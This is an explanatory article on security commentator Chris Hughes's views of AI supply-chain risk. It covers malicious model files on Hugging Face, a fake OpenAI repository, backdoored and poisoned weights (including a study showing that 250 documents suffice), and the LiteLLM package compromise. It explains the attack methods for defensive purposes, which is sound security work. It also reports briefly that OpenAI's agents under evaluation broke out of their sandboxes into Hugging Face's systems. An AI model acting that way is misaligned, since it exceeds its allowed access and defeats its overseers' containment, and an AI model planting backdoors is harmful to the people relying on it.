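# Chris Hughes on supply-chain risk in AI models and software

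## Chris Hughes's view of the AI supply chain

Chris Hughes is an American cybersecurity practitioner who writes and hosts Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, blog and podcast for people who defend organisations' computer systems. Much of his work concerns the software supply chain, which is the outside code, tools and services that an organisation uses to build and run its own software. Since 2023 he has also covered the AI supply chain, which is everything from outside that goes into an AI system, including models, datasets, code packages, tools and hosted services. He argues that the supply chain for AI models now needs securing about as much as the one for ordinary software, and that buyers need to know what their AI systems contain.

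An attacker who wants to get into a thousand companies can break into each one, but it takes less effort to tamper with a single component that they all install. Software companies have faced such tampering for years. AI gives attackers another kind of component to tamper with, the model itself, which companies often download from people they have never dealt with.

### Career and commercial ties

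Hughes came to the subject through government work. *Chris Hughes*, a profile from Aquia, the cybersecurity firm he co-founded and led as chief executive, describes him as an Air Force veteran and a former civil servant in the Navy and in FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies. He also worked on software supply chains as a fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence. He wrote *Software Transparency* with Tony Turner, and his later books are *Effective Vulnerability Management*, on how to handle large numbers of known software flaws, and *Securing Agentic AI*.

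Resilient Cyber began as articles and podcasts, and the weekly newsletter followed in 2024. In its first issue, Hughes said he already had more than 60,000 followers on LinkedIn. A typical issue comments on dozens of other people's reports, funding rounds and blog posts, with a paragraph or two on each. Much of what appears under his name is therefore summary, so his position has to come from the sentences where he argues in his own voice.

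Two of the companies he has worked with sell security products related to his subject. In *Chris Hughes Joins Endor Labs as Chief Security Advisor* (26 September 2023), Hughes announced that he was joining Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing open-source code. Its main selling point was reachability analysis, which checks whether an application can run the flawed part of a component. The company also supported software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. It then moved into AI. VentureBeat's *What open source AI models should your enterprise use?* reported that the company had begun scoring more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. In January 2025, Endor Labs launched a product that addresses the risk Hughes describes. It finds Hugging Face models inside a customer's Python applications,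 rates them and lets the customer limit their use.

His other post is at Zenity, an Israeli company that secures AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. Zenity's *Chris Hughes* lists him as vice-president of security strategy, without a start date. Fortune's *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* (2026) reports that Zenity raised the $125 million in August 2026 on a bet that the danger lies in agents acting on their own rather than in powerful models. Zenity therefore gains most when buyers worry about what agents do, and only indirectly when they worry about where a model came from.

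The newsletter also has sponsors. In June 2025 Resilient Cyber offered sponsors an audience of more than 45,000 subscribers, and the same issue advertised Cortex Cloud, a cloud security product. A later issue advertised Doppel, which sells protection against impersonation and other social engineering. Neither advertisement was for a tool that inspects AI models.

Hughes has advised a company that sells inventories, which gives him a reason to call missing inventories urgent. His estimates of how badly companies are doing deserve to be checked against evidence from people without that stake. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and he didn't adopt the case in *Software Transparency* for the sake of his job at Endor Labs, since the book came out in 2023, before he joined.

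### What goes into a chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries. Training a model from scratch would cost too much, so a developer downloads one from Hugging Face, a model hub where people upload and download models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a model on Hugging Face as a repository that holds configuration files, code and weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

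An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its makers have published the training data and code. With a closed model, the retailer would send each question to the developer's servers and get an answer back, without ever holding the weights.

The downloaded model was probably derived from another one. George Apostolopoulos, an engineer at Endor Labs whom SecurityWeek quotes, explains that developers typically derive models from other models, for example by refining one of Meta's Llama models for a particular job and uploading the result. If the original has a flaw, models derived from it can inherit that flaw. The retailer may know only the model it downloaded, and not the earlier ones it came from.

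Then comes the software. The developer installs code packages to load the model, pass questions to it and connect it to the delivery database. Each of those packages is a dependency, a component made by someone else that the system needs in order to run, and most bring further dependencies with them. Perhaps the chatbot also hands harder questions to a larger model hosted by another company. By launch day, control over the chatbot looks roughly like this:

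| Part of the chatbot | Who controls it | What the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | The laboratory that trained it | Its published description; often little about the training data |
| Refined version | Whoever uploaded it | The account name, the file types, the change history |
| Model hub | The company that runs the site | Its published rules and scan results |
| Code packages | Volunteers or companies | Source code, version numbers, known flaws |
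| Hosted model | The provider | The contract and the provider's documents |
| Instructions, delivery data and the retailer's own code | The retailer | Everything |

Only the last row belongs to the retailer. For the rest, the retailer depends on provenance, the record of where a component came from and how its makers built and changed it. An SBOM can cover the code packages well, but whether it also lists the model depends on who drew it up. A model is also harder to describe, because nobody can tell what it will do by reading its billions of weights the way a programmer reads a package's source code.

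Australian Signals Directorate (2025) guidance treats each component of an AI system as a possible way in for attackers, who could expose training data, degrade the system's performance or run malicious code, depending on the component. Similarly, *Start Clean with AI*, from Hughes's former industry allies at Endor Labs, treats open-weight language models as just another type of dependency, which a company can evaluate much as it evaluates open-source packages.

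### The argument from Software Transparency

Hughes's central argument is that organisations "need the ability to rapidly map their dependencies" when trouble at a supplier becomes urgent. He wrote this in issue 90 of Resilient Cyber in March 2026, restating an argument he and Turner had made in *Software Transparency*.

A supply-chain attack begins when attackers compromise a supplier and slip malicious code into a release. Someone notices and publishes the name of the component and the bad version numbers. Every customer must then find out whether it runs that version, on which machines, and which passwords and keys those machines could reach. Until it knows, it cannot decide what to shut down or which passwords to replace, and the attackers can keep using whatever they stole. A company can look up the answer if it has an up-to-date list of components; otherwise it has to start asking its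 developers.

A list of this kind shortens the time between a warning and the response to it. It does not prevent attacks, and it helps only after someone else has found and named the problem.

Hughes thought an attack that week had tested the idea. Attackers had planted password- and key-stealing code in LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use to communicate with models. He asked how many organisations could say within hours whether they were exposed, and answered "not nearly enough". He based this on what he had seen in his work and cited no survey, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's impression, though a plausible one.

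Hughes's view of open-source maintainers also helps explain why he puts so much weight on the user's own knowledge. In December 2023 he reviewed new guidelines on secure AI from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to hold their suppliers to the same standards as themselves. Hughes objected in Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* that open-source maintainers "are not suppliers". They give their code away as is and owe its users nothing, so a company has no contract through which to demand better security. It can, however, find out which projects it relies on and manage the risk itself. He added that most organisations understood their dependencies very poorly. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot, because the retailer has no contract with the stranger who refined its model or the volunteer who maintains its code.

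Issue 90 also contains the sentence that comes closest to summing up Hughes's position on AI. He wrote that the supply chain for AI models "is becoming as critical to secure as the ...", and that the ways of attacking it are "different but equally consequential".

Hughes made that remark while commenting on a podcast about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model and so copies some of its abilities. He recalled Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese laboratories had done this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation harms the company whose model is copied, not the furniture retailer, which fears that the model it downloaded is unsafe. The attack on LiteLLM, which dominated the issue, went through an ordinary code package. Issue 90 therefore gives strong evidence that the software around AI models is under attack, but hardly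 any that tampered models are doing comparable damage. "Equally consequential" is Hughes's judgement, which needs support from other sources.

### How the view developed, 2023 to 2026

Hughes came to AI from work on software inventories. Over six weeks in late 2023, Resilient Cyber published his essays on the quality of software bills of materials (SBOMs), the difficulty of naming software consistently, and the US National Security Agency's advice about open source and SBOMs. The review of the CISA guidelines appeared during the same weeks. It treats AI largely as a new case of a familiar problem, with some new attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data.

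By March 2024, Hughes was writing about AI models as items to inventory. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* walks through a document from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He noted that Hugging Face had become widely used, and applied to AI the old saying that you cannot protect what you do not know you have. OWASP recommended including AI components in SBOMs, and Hughes passed this on with evident approval. He also noted that CycloneDX, one of the leading SBOM formats, now supported bills of materials for machine learning. That September, he devoted an episode of the Resilient Cyber podcast to the AI supply chain, with Helen Oakley as his guest.

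His focus then began to shift. In December 2024 Resilient Cyber published his essay on AI agents and cybersecurity, and through 2025 he wrote more about governing AI inside companies than about where models come from. His Resilient Cyber essays that summer included one on a catalogue of AI security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and another on an IBM report about companies that adopt AI without oversight. He still held that visibility comes first, but when he described in June 2025 what an AI inventory should contain, he used a list from Noma Security, another vendor. The list included each model's lineage and its links to data.

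In 2026 Hughes began to argue explicitly for this change of emphasis. Issue 90 also says that nobody can secure agents "solely through pre-deployment scanning", because agents make decisions while they run that no earlier check can predict. Hughes wants continuous monitoring, and rules that software enforces at the moment an agent acts. This is in slight tension with the case for inventories, because a component list records what a system contained when someone compiled it, and an agent may fetch a new tool or package an hour later. The two approaches are compatible if software keeps the list current, but a company with a limited budget would still have to choose which to buy first. One of his articles on Zenity's site has the subtitle "Why Agents Now Define AI Risk", which suggests he would start with monitoring and enforcement.

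His employer, Zenity, also has an interest in promoting this view. He has written about agents since at least 2024, but Zenity's page lists no start date for him, so it is unclear whether he formed the view before or after taking the job.

### What he values in open models

Hughes has never argued for avoiding open source. In a 2023 post for Endor Labs, he reported that open-source code made up 60 to 80% of a modern codebase, that 81% of codebases had at least one vulnerability, and that 85% contained components more than four years out of date. He concluded that developers should still use open source, but that they needed tools to identify which flaws mattered. He also warned that security teams would drive developers away by sending them too many warnings.

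He has since made a similar but sharper argument about AI. In June and July 2026, Resilient Cyber published two of his essays against restricting access to capable models. The June essay is subtitled "We're restricting the tools defenders need most". The subtitle of the July essay, *How America Talked Itself Into Chinese Open Source AI*, includes the phrase "why restriction hurts defenders more than attackers".

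That same month, Hugging Face disclosed an incident that closely fitted this thesis, in which an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* that the safety limits built into American models got in the way of the company's defence, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. This one case shows how restriction can hurt defenders, but not that it hurts them more in general. Open-weight models also have more routine advantages. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them to stay the same, since no provider can alter or withdraw a model already in use. It adds that the most capable models it has tested have consistently been closed.

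Hughes wants companies to be free to use open models and to know what they are using. These aims conflict most over Chinese open-weight models, because a defender may need one in an emergency but have little idea what went into its training.

### Where others may part from him

A reader can accept the argument about speed and still doubt much of what Hughes concludes from it. Anyone can upload a model to a hub, and some common file types can run hidden code when a user opens them. But the number of bad files on a hub is weak evidence of how many companies have loaded one or how much harm resulted. If few companies have and the harm was small, securing the model supply chain is less urgent than he suggests.

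Hughes's best example in 2026 was a compromised code package, so a sceptic could reply that AI companies mostly need to do ordinary software security properly. His claim that models deserve equal attention depends on whether attacks through model weights are a practical threat or still largely confined to the laboratory.

Disclosure is the hardest of the three to judge. A list of components helps when a warning names one of them. But if someone has trained a model to misbehave on a secret signal, its inventory entry may be complete, with an accurate name and a known maker, and still not reveal the problem to the retailer. How far Hughes's remedy extends beyond the software for which he and Turner first proposed it depends on how much a buyer could learn from a fuller record, and on whether model makers would supply one.

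## Malicious and poisoned models on Hugging Face

Hughes has said little in his own voice about malicious models, and on models he mostly passes on other people's research. The supply-chain items in the four May 2026 issues of his newsletter, Resilient Cyber, dealt mainly with code packages, leaked passwords and attacks on developers. Issue 96 describes Model Provenance Kit, a free tool from the network company Cisco that compares models' weights to work out whether one descends from another. Hughes commented that proof of a model's origin "is a supply chain control", but his comment didn't address how common bad models are. A week later, in issue 97, he relayed several warnings about poisoned data.

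Hughes's closest remark on public hubs is about code package sites. In issue 96, he wrote that the trust assumptions behind them were "designed for a different era". The criticism applies to Hugging Face at least as well, but the evidence has to come from the companies that scan the site, and most of them sell protection against what they find.

### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

To share a model, a developer has to turn it from objects in a running program into a file that others can load, a step called serialization. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in serialization format called pickle.

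A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows one by one to rebuild saved objects. An instruction might create a number, add it to a list, fetch a function from a code library, or call that function with certain values. Pickle lets files fetch and call functions because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code.

Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with a model. An attacker can therefore add instructions that fetch a function for running system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice. When a developer at the furniture retailer loads the file, the command runs with all the developer's access, before anyone has used the model. If the rest of the file holds genuine weights, the chatbot works normally and nobody notices anything wrong.

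Many models on Hugging Face use the traditional file format of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. The security company ReversingLabs describes that format as basically a compressed pickle file. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* reports PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands on loading and downloaded further material. Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger by accepting only a short list of functions, unless the developer turns the restriction off.

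Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to remove the problem. A safetensors file starts with an index that gives the name, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so the loading program can only copy numbers into memory.

This protects the retailer from the weights file, but a repository can also hold other files, including Python code. According to the security blog Hive Security, Hugging Face's standard loading software ignores such code unless the developer switches on the trust_remote_code option. Some unusual models don't work without it, which gives developers a reason to switch it on for a stranger's model.

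Hugging Face's service for converting older model files to safetensors, the safer format, once had a weakness of its own. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* relays a finding by the security company HiddenLayer that attackers could hijack the service and take over any model a user submitted for conversion. The converted file would not run code when loaded, but it could contain weights the attacker had changed.

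### What the scans have found

In early 2024 the software company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that seemed to contain malicious code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that about half could hijack objects on a user's device and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can control the machine. About 95% used PyTorch. One of them, goober2, tried to open a reverse shell to an outside address. Like many of the others, it appeared to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers had made it. A developer who loaded one of the models could still have been harmed, but the find is weak evidence of how much interest criminals had in the site.

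In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. They did not imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack.

The method relied on broken files. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so an attacker can put malicious ones near the start and damage the file further on. The malicious instructions then run before loading stops with an error. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the open-source industry body's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, records that Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them. The developers of Picklescan, a tool that checks pickle files, then improved it to catch threats in broken ones.

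Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported much larger totals. In *4M Models Scanned*, a joint post with Hugging Face from April 2025, it reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. It had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, and flagged nearly 4% of the repositories.

Protect AI's figures can't be compared directly with JFrog's hundred because the two companies were counting different things. A scanner may flag a file as unsafe if it contains something that could run harmful code, or as suspicious if it contains something unusual that the scanner cannot identify. Calling a file malicious requires evidence that its author meant harm. The 51,700 flagged models can include one whose author carelessly saved it with an odd but innocent function in the pickle file. Protect AI's total, which averages about seven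 issues per flagged model, does not separate such models from attacks.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, counted more than 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. A hundred malicious models would be one in 25,000 of those, though the site was much smaller when JFrog searched it.

Neither proportion is the retailer's chance of loading a bad model, because some models have millions of downloads and most have hardly any. 5stars217's *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) makes this point from the attacker's side. The author had used malicious models in bug-bounty work and in authorised attacks on companies, and worried less about their existence than about what gets people to run them. Without some trick, nobody would ever open a malicious model in such an enormous repository. Hugging Face's organisation accounts helped attackers most, because an attacker could register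 one that looked like a real company's, and engineers would take its files for official ones.

### The fake OpenAI model of May 2026

Attackers used a similar trick in the most serious of these cases. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers used typosquatting, imitating a trusted name so that people would mistake the copy for the original. They uploaded their repository under the account name Open-OSS and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but changed one part of the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run a script.

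The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website, so the attackers could change the command at any time without editing the repository, where a scanner might have detected the change. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads. One downloaded program set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore what came next, and the last one stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine.

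All of this happened in scripts stored alongside the model. Safetensors would not have stopped it, because users never had to load any weights, and a tool that checks only pickle files would have missed it. Leaving trust_remote_code off would not have helped either, since users ran the script themselves.

In under 18 hours, the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thought both numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer reported no victims. Popularity on a hub is poor evidence of safety, because attackers can fake it within a day.

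HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded under another account on 24 April. Their names borrowed from those of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the attackers' web addresses had earlier served malware connected to a fake package on npm, the main site for JavaScript code, so HiddenLayer thought the two campaigns might be linked.

If they are linked, criminals who already attack code packages have started to use Hugging Face as well. That would support Hughes's view that the two supply chains belong together. It would not show that AI models bring a new kind of danger, because the attackers used nothing specific to AI and could have hidden the same script in any popular download. Hughes did not discuss the case in issue 97 of Resilient Cyber, which came out the week after HiddenLayer's report and whose main supply-chain item was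 about a worm in code packages.

### Poisoned weights

A model can do harm without containing any malicious code. Someone can poison a model by training or altering its weights so that it misbehaves, often only in response to a particular trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. For example, the retailer's chatbot might answer questions about deliveries correctly for months, then send any customer who types a certain phrase to a fraudulent payment page. A file scan cannot detect the backdoor because it looks for code, and the poisoned weights are just numbers. The safetensors format does not help either, because it stores those numbers unchanged.

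The French company Mithril Security demonstrated the idea in 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. It took an open model from the research group EleutherAI and edited the weights so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test, so anyone relying on test scores would have missed the change.

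Mithril could alter the weights directly. An outsider who wants to poison a model from a well-known laboratory has to do so through its training data, for example by publishing web pages that the laboratory will later collect. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to supply a certain percentage of that data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model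 would produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Almost anyone could write and publish 250 web pages.

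The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little harm. It may take more than 250 documents to teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code. A model with 13 billion weights is also small compared with the leading models. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past a laboratory's filters. Later training could also weaken a backdoor that did get in.

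In issue 97, Hughes cited research accepted by the security conference USENIX Security in which an even smaller number was enough. With five malicious texts in a database of millions, an attack succeeded 90% of the time. The attack targets systems that look up documents before answering and rely on whatever they find, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The retailer could delete the five texts from its database once it found them, but it has no way to delete a learned behavior from a model's weights. Hughes also wrote that American agencies had confirmed in May 2025 that adversaries were poisoning AI systems through their training data, but he didn't name any affected system.

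Cisco's tool offers some help here, of the kind Hughes usually has in mind. If a laboratory announces that one of its models contains a backdoor, the retailer could use the tool to check whether its own model descends from that one, even if the uploader never mentioned the connection. The tool's reference collection covers about 150 original models, according to issue 96 of Resilient Cyber. The tool identifies a model's ancestors but cannot tell whether any of them is poisoned.

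### How much danger remains

The record partly supports the view that Hugging Face has already dealt with most of this risk. It scans uploads, promotes safetensors and marks the accounts of verified organisations. Many of the models JFrog found looked like the work of researchers, as did the two ReversingLabs found. HiddenLayer found a real criminal campaign, but Hugging Face took the main repository down by the day after HiddenLayer identified it. None of the three cases included a named company that had lost money or data.

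The three defences do not cover the same attacks, however:

| Attack | File scanning | Safetensors | Verified publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Catches known tricks | Prevents it | Makes it unlikely |
| Script beside the model | May miss it | No effect | Exposes an impostor |
| Weights poisoned by the uploader | No effect | No effect | Makes it unlikely |
| Weights poisoned through public training text | No effect | No effect | No effect |

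The sceptic is largely right about malware. If the retailer takes only safetensors files from verified accounts, sticks to a fixed version and never runs a stranger's script, it avoids nearly everything the scanning companies have found, at almost no expense. It still has to trust Hugging Face's own security, which an AI agent attacked in July 2026. It also gives up most of the refined models that make the site useful, because many come from unverified individuals.

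The claim that harm is rare deserves more caution, because confirmed cases probably understate the damage, though nobody knows by how much. A developer whose passwords leak through a fake model may never learn how the thieves got them, and a company that does find out has little reason to announce it.

The usual defences do almost nothing against poisoned weights, but the evidence for this threat still comes from demonstrations and experiments. That evidence does not yet support Hughes's judgement that attacks on models are "equally consequential" to attacks on software. It is still a reason for the retailer to care who made its model and to limit what the chatbot can access. An attacker would gain little from a backdoor in a chatbot that can only look up one customer's delivery date.

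## Compromised software around the model

Attacks on the software around AI models also happen outside experiments. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP used that software to steal working passwords and keys. In issue 90 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes called the attack the biggest story of the week.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build systems, which automatically test, package and publish each new version of their code. A build system holds secrets, such as the token (a digital key) that lets it publish to a public download site, and a malicious tool running there can often read them.

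TeamPCP already had credentials stolen from Aqua. Hughes later wrote in Resilient Cyber that the group got them with an AI-assisted tool and about $150. On 19 March, the group used them to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to alter two add-ons that run Trivy in automated builds on GitHub. Projects that used any of these ran the attackers' code along with the scanner.

One of those projects was LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to more than 100 model providers. Hughes wrote that the attackers took LiteLLM's publishing token from Trivy's build system. *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) places the theft in LiteLLM's own build system, where a malicious copy of Trivy, running as a security check, read the token from memory. Underhill's version makes more sense, because Trivy's builds had no obvious reason to hold LiteLLM's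 token.

On 24 March TeamPCP used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. The group did not need to change LiteLLM's official source code, so a developer who read that code would have found nothing wrong. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when someone started LiteLLM's proxy service. Version 1.82.8 also included a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used it.

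The code searched for passwords, keys for cloud and AI providers, and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. It also installed a program that regularly checked another server for new commands, so deleting LiteLLM might not end the attack. Hughes advised anyone who had installed either version to assume that the attackers had all their credentials.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack while using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A Cursor plug-in had pulled in the malicious package. The plug-in used MCP, a common standard for connecting AI tools to other software. Hughes described the coding tool as "both the vector and the detection mechanism", which overstates its role in detection, because McMahon was the one who worked out what the package was.

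### Finding out who was exposed

Hughes concluded that few organisations could tell within hours whether they had the bad versions. Suppose the furniture retailer hears about the LiteLLM compromise on the afternoon of 24 March. It runs thirty applications, and its chatbot uses LiteLLM to pass difficult questions to a larger hosted model.

If the retailer has a current inventory, an engineer searches it for LiteLLM and finds two applications. The chatbot has an older version and is safe. The other application, which summarises customer reviews, was rebuilt that morning and contains version 1.82.8. The inventory also shows which server this application runs on and which keys that server holds. By evening the team has disconnected the server and replaced one database password and the keys for two AI providers.

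Without an inventory, the engineer has to ask every team whether it uses LiteLLM. Some developers wrongly say no because LiteLLM came in with another package and they have never heard of it. The review tool is set to install the newest version, so someone must search the build logs to find out which version that was. This could take days, and meanwhile the retailer must either replace every password it has or leave the stolen ones working.

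But the inventory has to cover more than the finished applications. Hughes asked about Trivy 0.69.4 as well as LiteLLM, and a list of the chatbot's components would omit Trivy, a scanner that runs during the build but isn't part of the product. It would also omit developers' laptops, where packages fetched by coding tools are likely to end up. The retailer needs old records too, because PyPI had blocked LiteLLM by the time issue 90 came out, and an inventory of only current versions might show no problem even after the keys had been stolen.

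In his later essay for Resilient Cyber, Hughes was less confident about inventories than in issue 90. He wrote that scanning and SBOMs were "not worthless" but "reactive by design", and that the organisations compromised in March had been following current standards, though he cited no survey of the victims. The essay also promotes an alternative from Chainguard, a company that sells packages rebuilt from verified source code. But the timing of the LiteLLM attack supports his point, because the thieves could have the keys within moments of installation. Even the best inventory could then only help the retailer identify which keys to replace.

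### Version labels that can move

TeamPCP's changes to the GitHub add-ons spread quickly because many projects relied on mutable references. Developers usually request an add-on by a version tag such as "v1.2", which is mutable because whoever controls the repository can point it at different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on one of Trivy's add-ons. Builds that had used the same tag for months then began running the attackers' code, although nobody had edited the projects.

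Using a hash avoids this problem. A hash is a long string of characters calculated from the contents of a snapshot, and changing any of them changes the hash. A developer who requests an add-on by its hash, a practice known as pinning, keeps getting the same code even if the tags move. Issue 90 of Resilient Cyber passed on advice to check for pinning.

The attackers released new versions of LiteLLM instead of changing existing ones, so the attack exposed projects set to install the newest version but not those pinned to an exact earlier one.

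A pinned component gets no security fixes until someone updates it. Hughes's essay discusses a dilemma that Chainguard describes: a company may install a poisoned release if it updates too quickly, or leave a known flaw open if it updates too slowly. Often no update is available. In July, issue 104 of Resilient Cyber cited an Endor Labs count showing that maintainers had fixed fewer than 5% of thousands of recently confirmed flaws.

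One middle option is to wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent fixes. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. But waiting works partly because other people install releases sooner and find the problems. McMahon found the attack only because the package had reached his machine.

Developers download models in the same trusting way. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 leading open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models. They automatically scanned the code for commands that download models, datasets or individual files from the Hugging Face hub. They counted a download as safe only if the code pinned it to a hash. They counted it as misconfigured if the code gave no version, or gave only a tag or a branch (a label for the latest state of the files). The publisher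 of a misconfigured download can change what the user receives.

| Result | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 3% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

Hinds and Kammel's figure of 99% misconfigured includes the partially safe group. It doesn't mean that anyone had attacked these projects or that their models were malicious. But if a thief took over a model publisher's account, the next download could bring different weights without warning. Public repositories also include demonstrations and teaching code, so the figure doesn't measure the share of companies' live systems at risk. Even so, only two of the 1,668 repositories were safe, so most companies probably don't pin their models.

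The retailer can fix this by adding one hash to its code. The hash protects the retailer from later changes to the model, but does not show that the model was sound in the first place. Hinds and Kammel also describe pinned downloads as "immune to upstream manipulation", which is too strong. A developer who asks Hugging Face for a particular hash still relies on the site to send the matching files, unless the developer's own software recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

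### Depending on one hub

Hugging Face's own security therefore matters to everyone who downloads from it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating.

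Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had verified that its own published software was clean. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and the applications that users host on the site, saying only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The findings are reassuring, but they come from the company itself, three days after the attack ended.

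The July intrusion apparently changed nothing in the retailer's chatbot. A similar intruder who wanted to do damage might have been able to replace a popular model at its source. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI model had to imitate a trusted publisher and inflate their download count. Someone in control of the hub could change the genuine model under its real name, with the publisher's verified badge still beside it, and reach every user whose code downloads the latest version.

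Hughes kept returning to the incident in Resilient Cyber. His 27 August headline mentioned OpenAI's post-mortem, "sandboxes that don't hold" (isolated test environments) and a reported bid by the chipmaker Nvidia for Hugging Face. His 3 September headline included "Incident Drama Continues". Both headlines present the intrusion as a story about agents and the companies responsible for them. Neither suggests that anyone had altered public models, which fits what Hugging Face found.

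Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to the newsletter *Weekly Intel* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to everyone and strengthen its infrastructure. More money could make the site safer, but the sale would also give control of the largest source of open-weight models to a company that sells the chips many of them run on. The retailer can limit its dependence on any owner by keeping its own copy of the model it has tested and its hash.

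### A new problem or an old one

TeamPCP used an AI-assisted tool to get into Aqua, but stole passwords and keys by tampering with ordinary code rather than through an AI model. Pinning, inventories, and tokens with limited powers were the useful defences, and any software company could have used them. Other attackers did much the same to software with no special connection to AI. In his Resilient Cyber essay, Hughes counts five projects compromised between 19 and 31 March. The last was Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and Microsoft blamed a North Korean state group for that attack. In May, a worm compromised 42 JavaScript packages in six minutes, as issue 97 of Resilient Cyber reported.

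In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan, a co-founder of ReversingLabs, argues that nearly all of the year's incidents involving AI agents "ran through the software supply chain" and had little to do with how capable the models were. ReversingLabs sells tools for checking that supply chain, so the argument suits his business. But if he is right, the retailer should secure its code packages before it pays for a separate product to protect its models.

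The opposing case is that AI changes how outside code gets into software and what an attacker can do with it. Coding assistants can install packages that no person has chosen or reviewed. Hughes reported that GitHub was handling 275 million commits, or saved code changes, a week in April 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be about 14 times that of 2025. He argues that AI tools bring in more open-source packages as they write code, faster than security teams can check them. AI applications also keep valuable access keys in one place, so one compromised copy of LiteLLM could expose a company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and several cloud providers at once.

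A replaced model is also much harder to examine than a replaced package. Analysts could read the malicious LiteLLM code and list what it stole within days, but nobody could do that with altered weights. OWASP makes a similar distinction in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the list has one entry for supply-chain risks and another for data and model poisoning.

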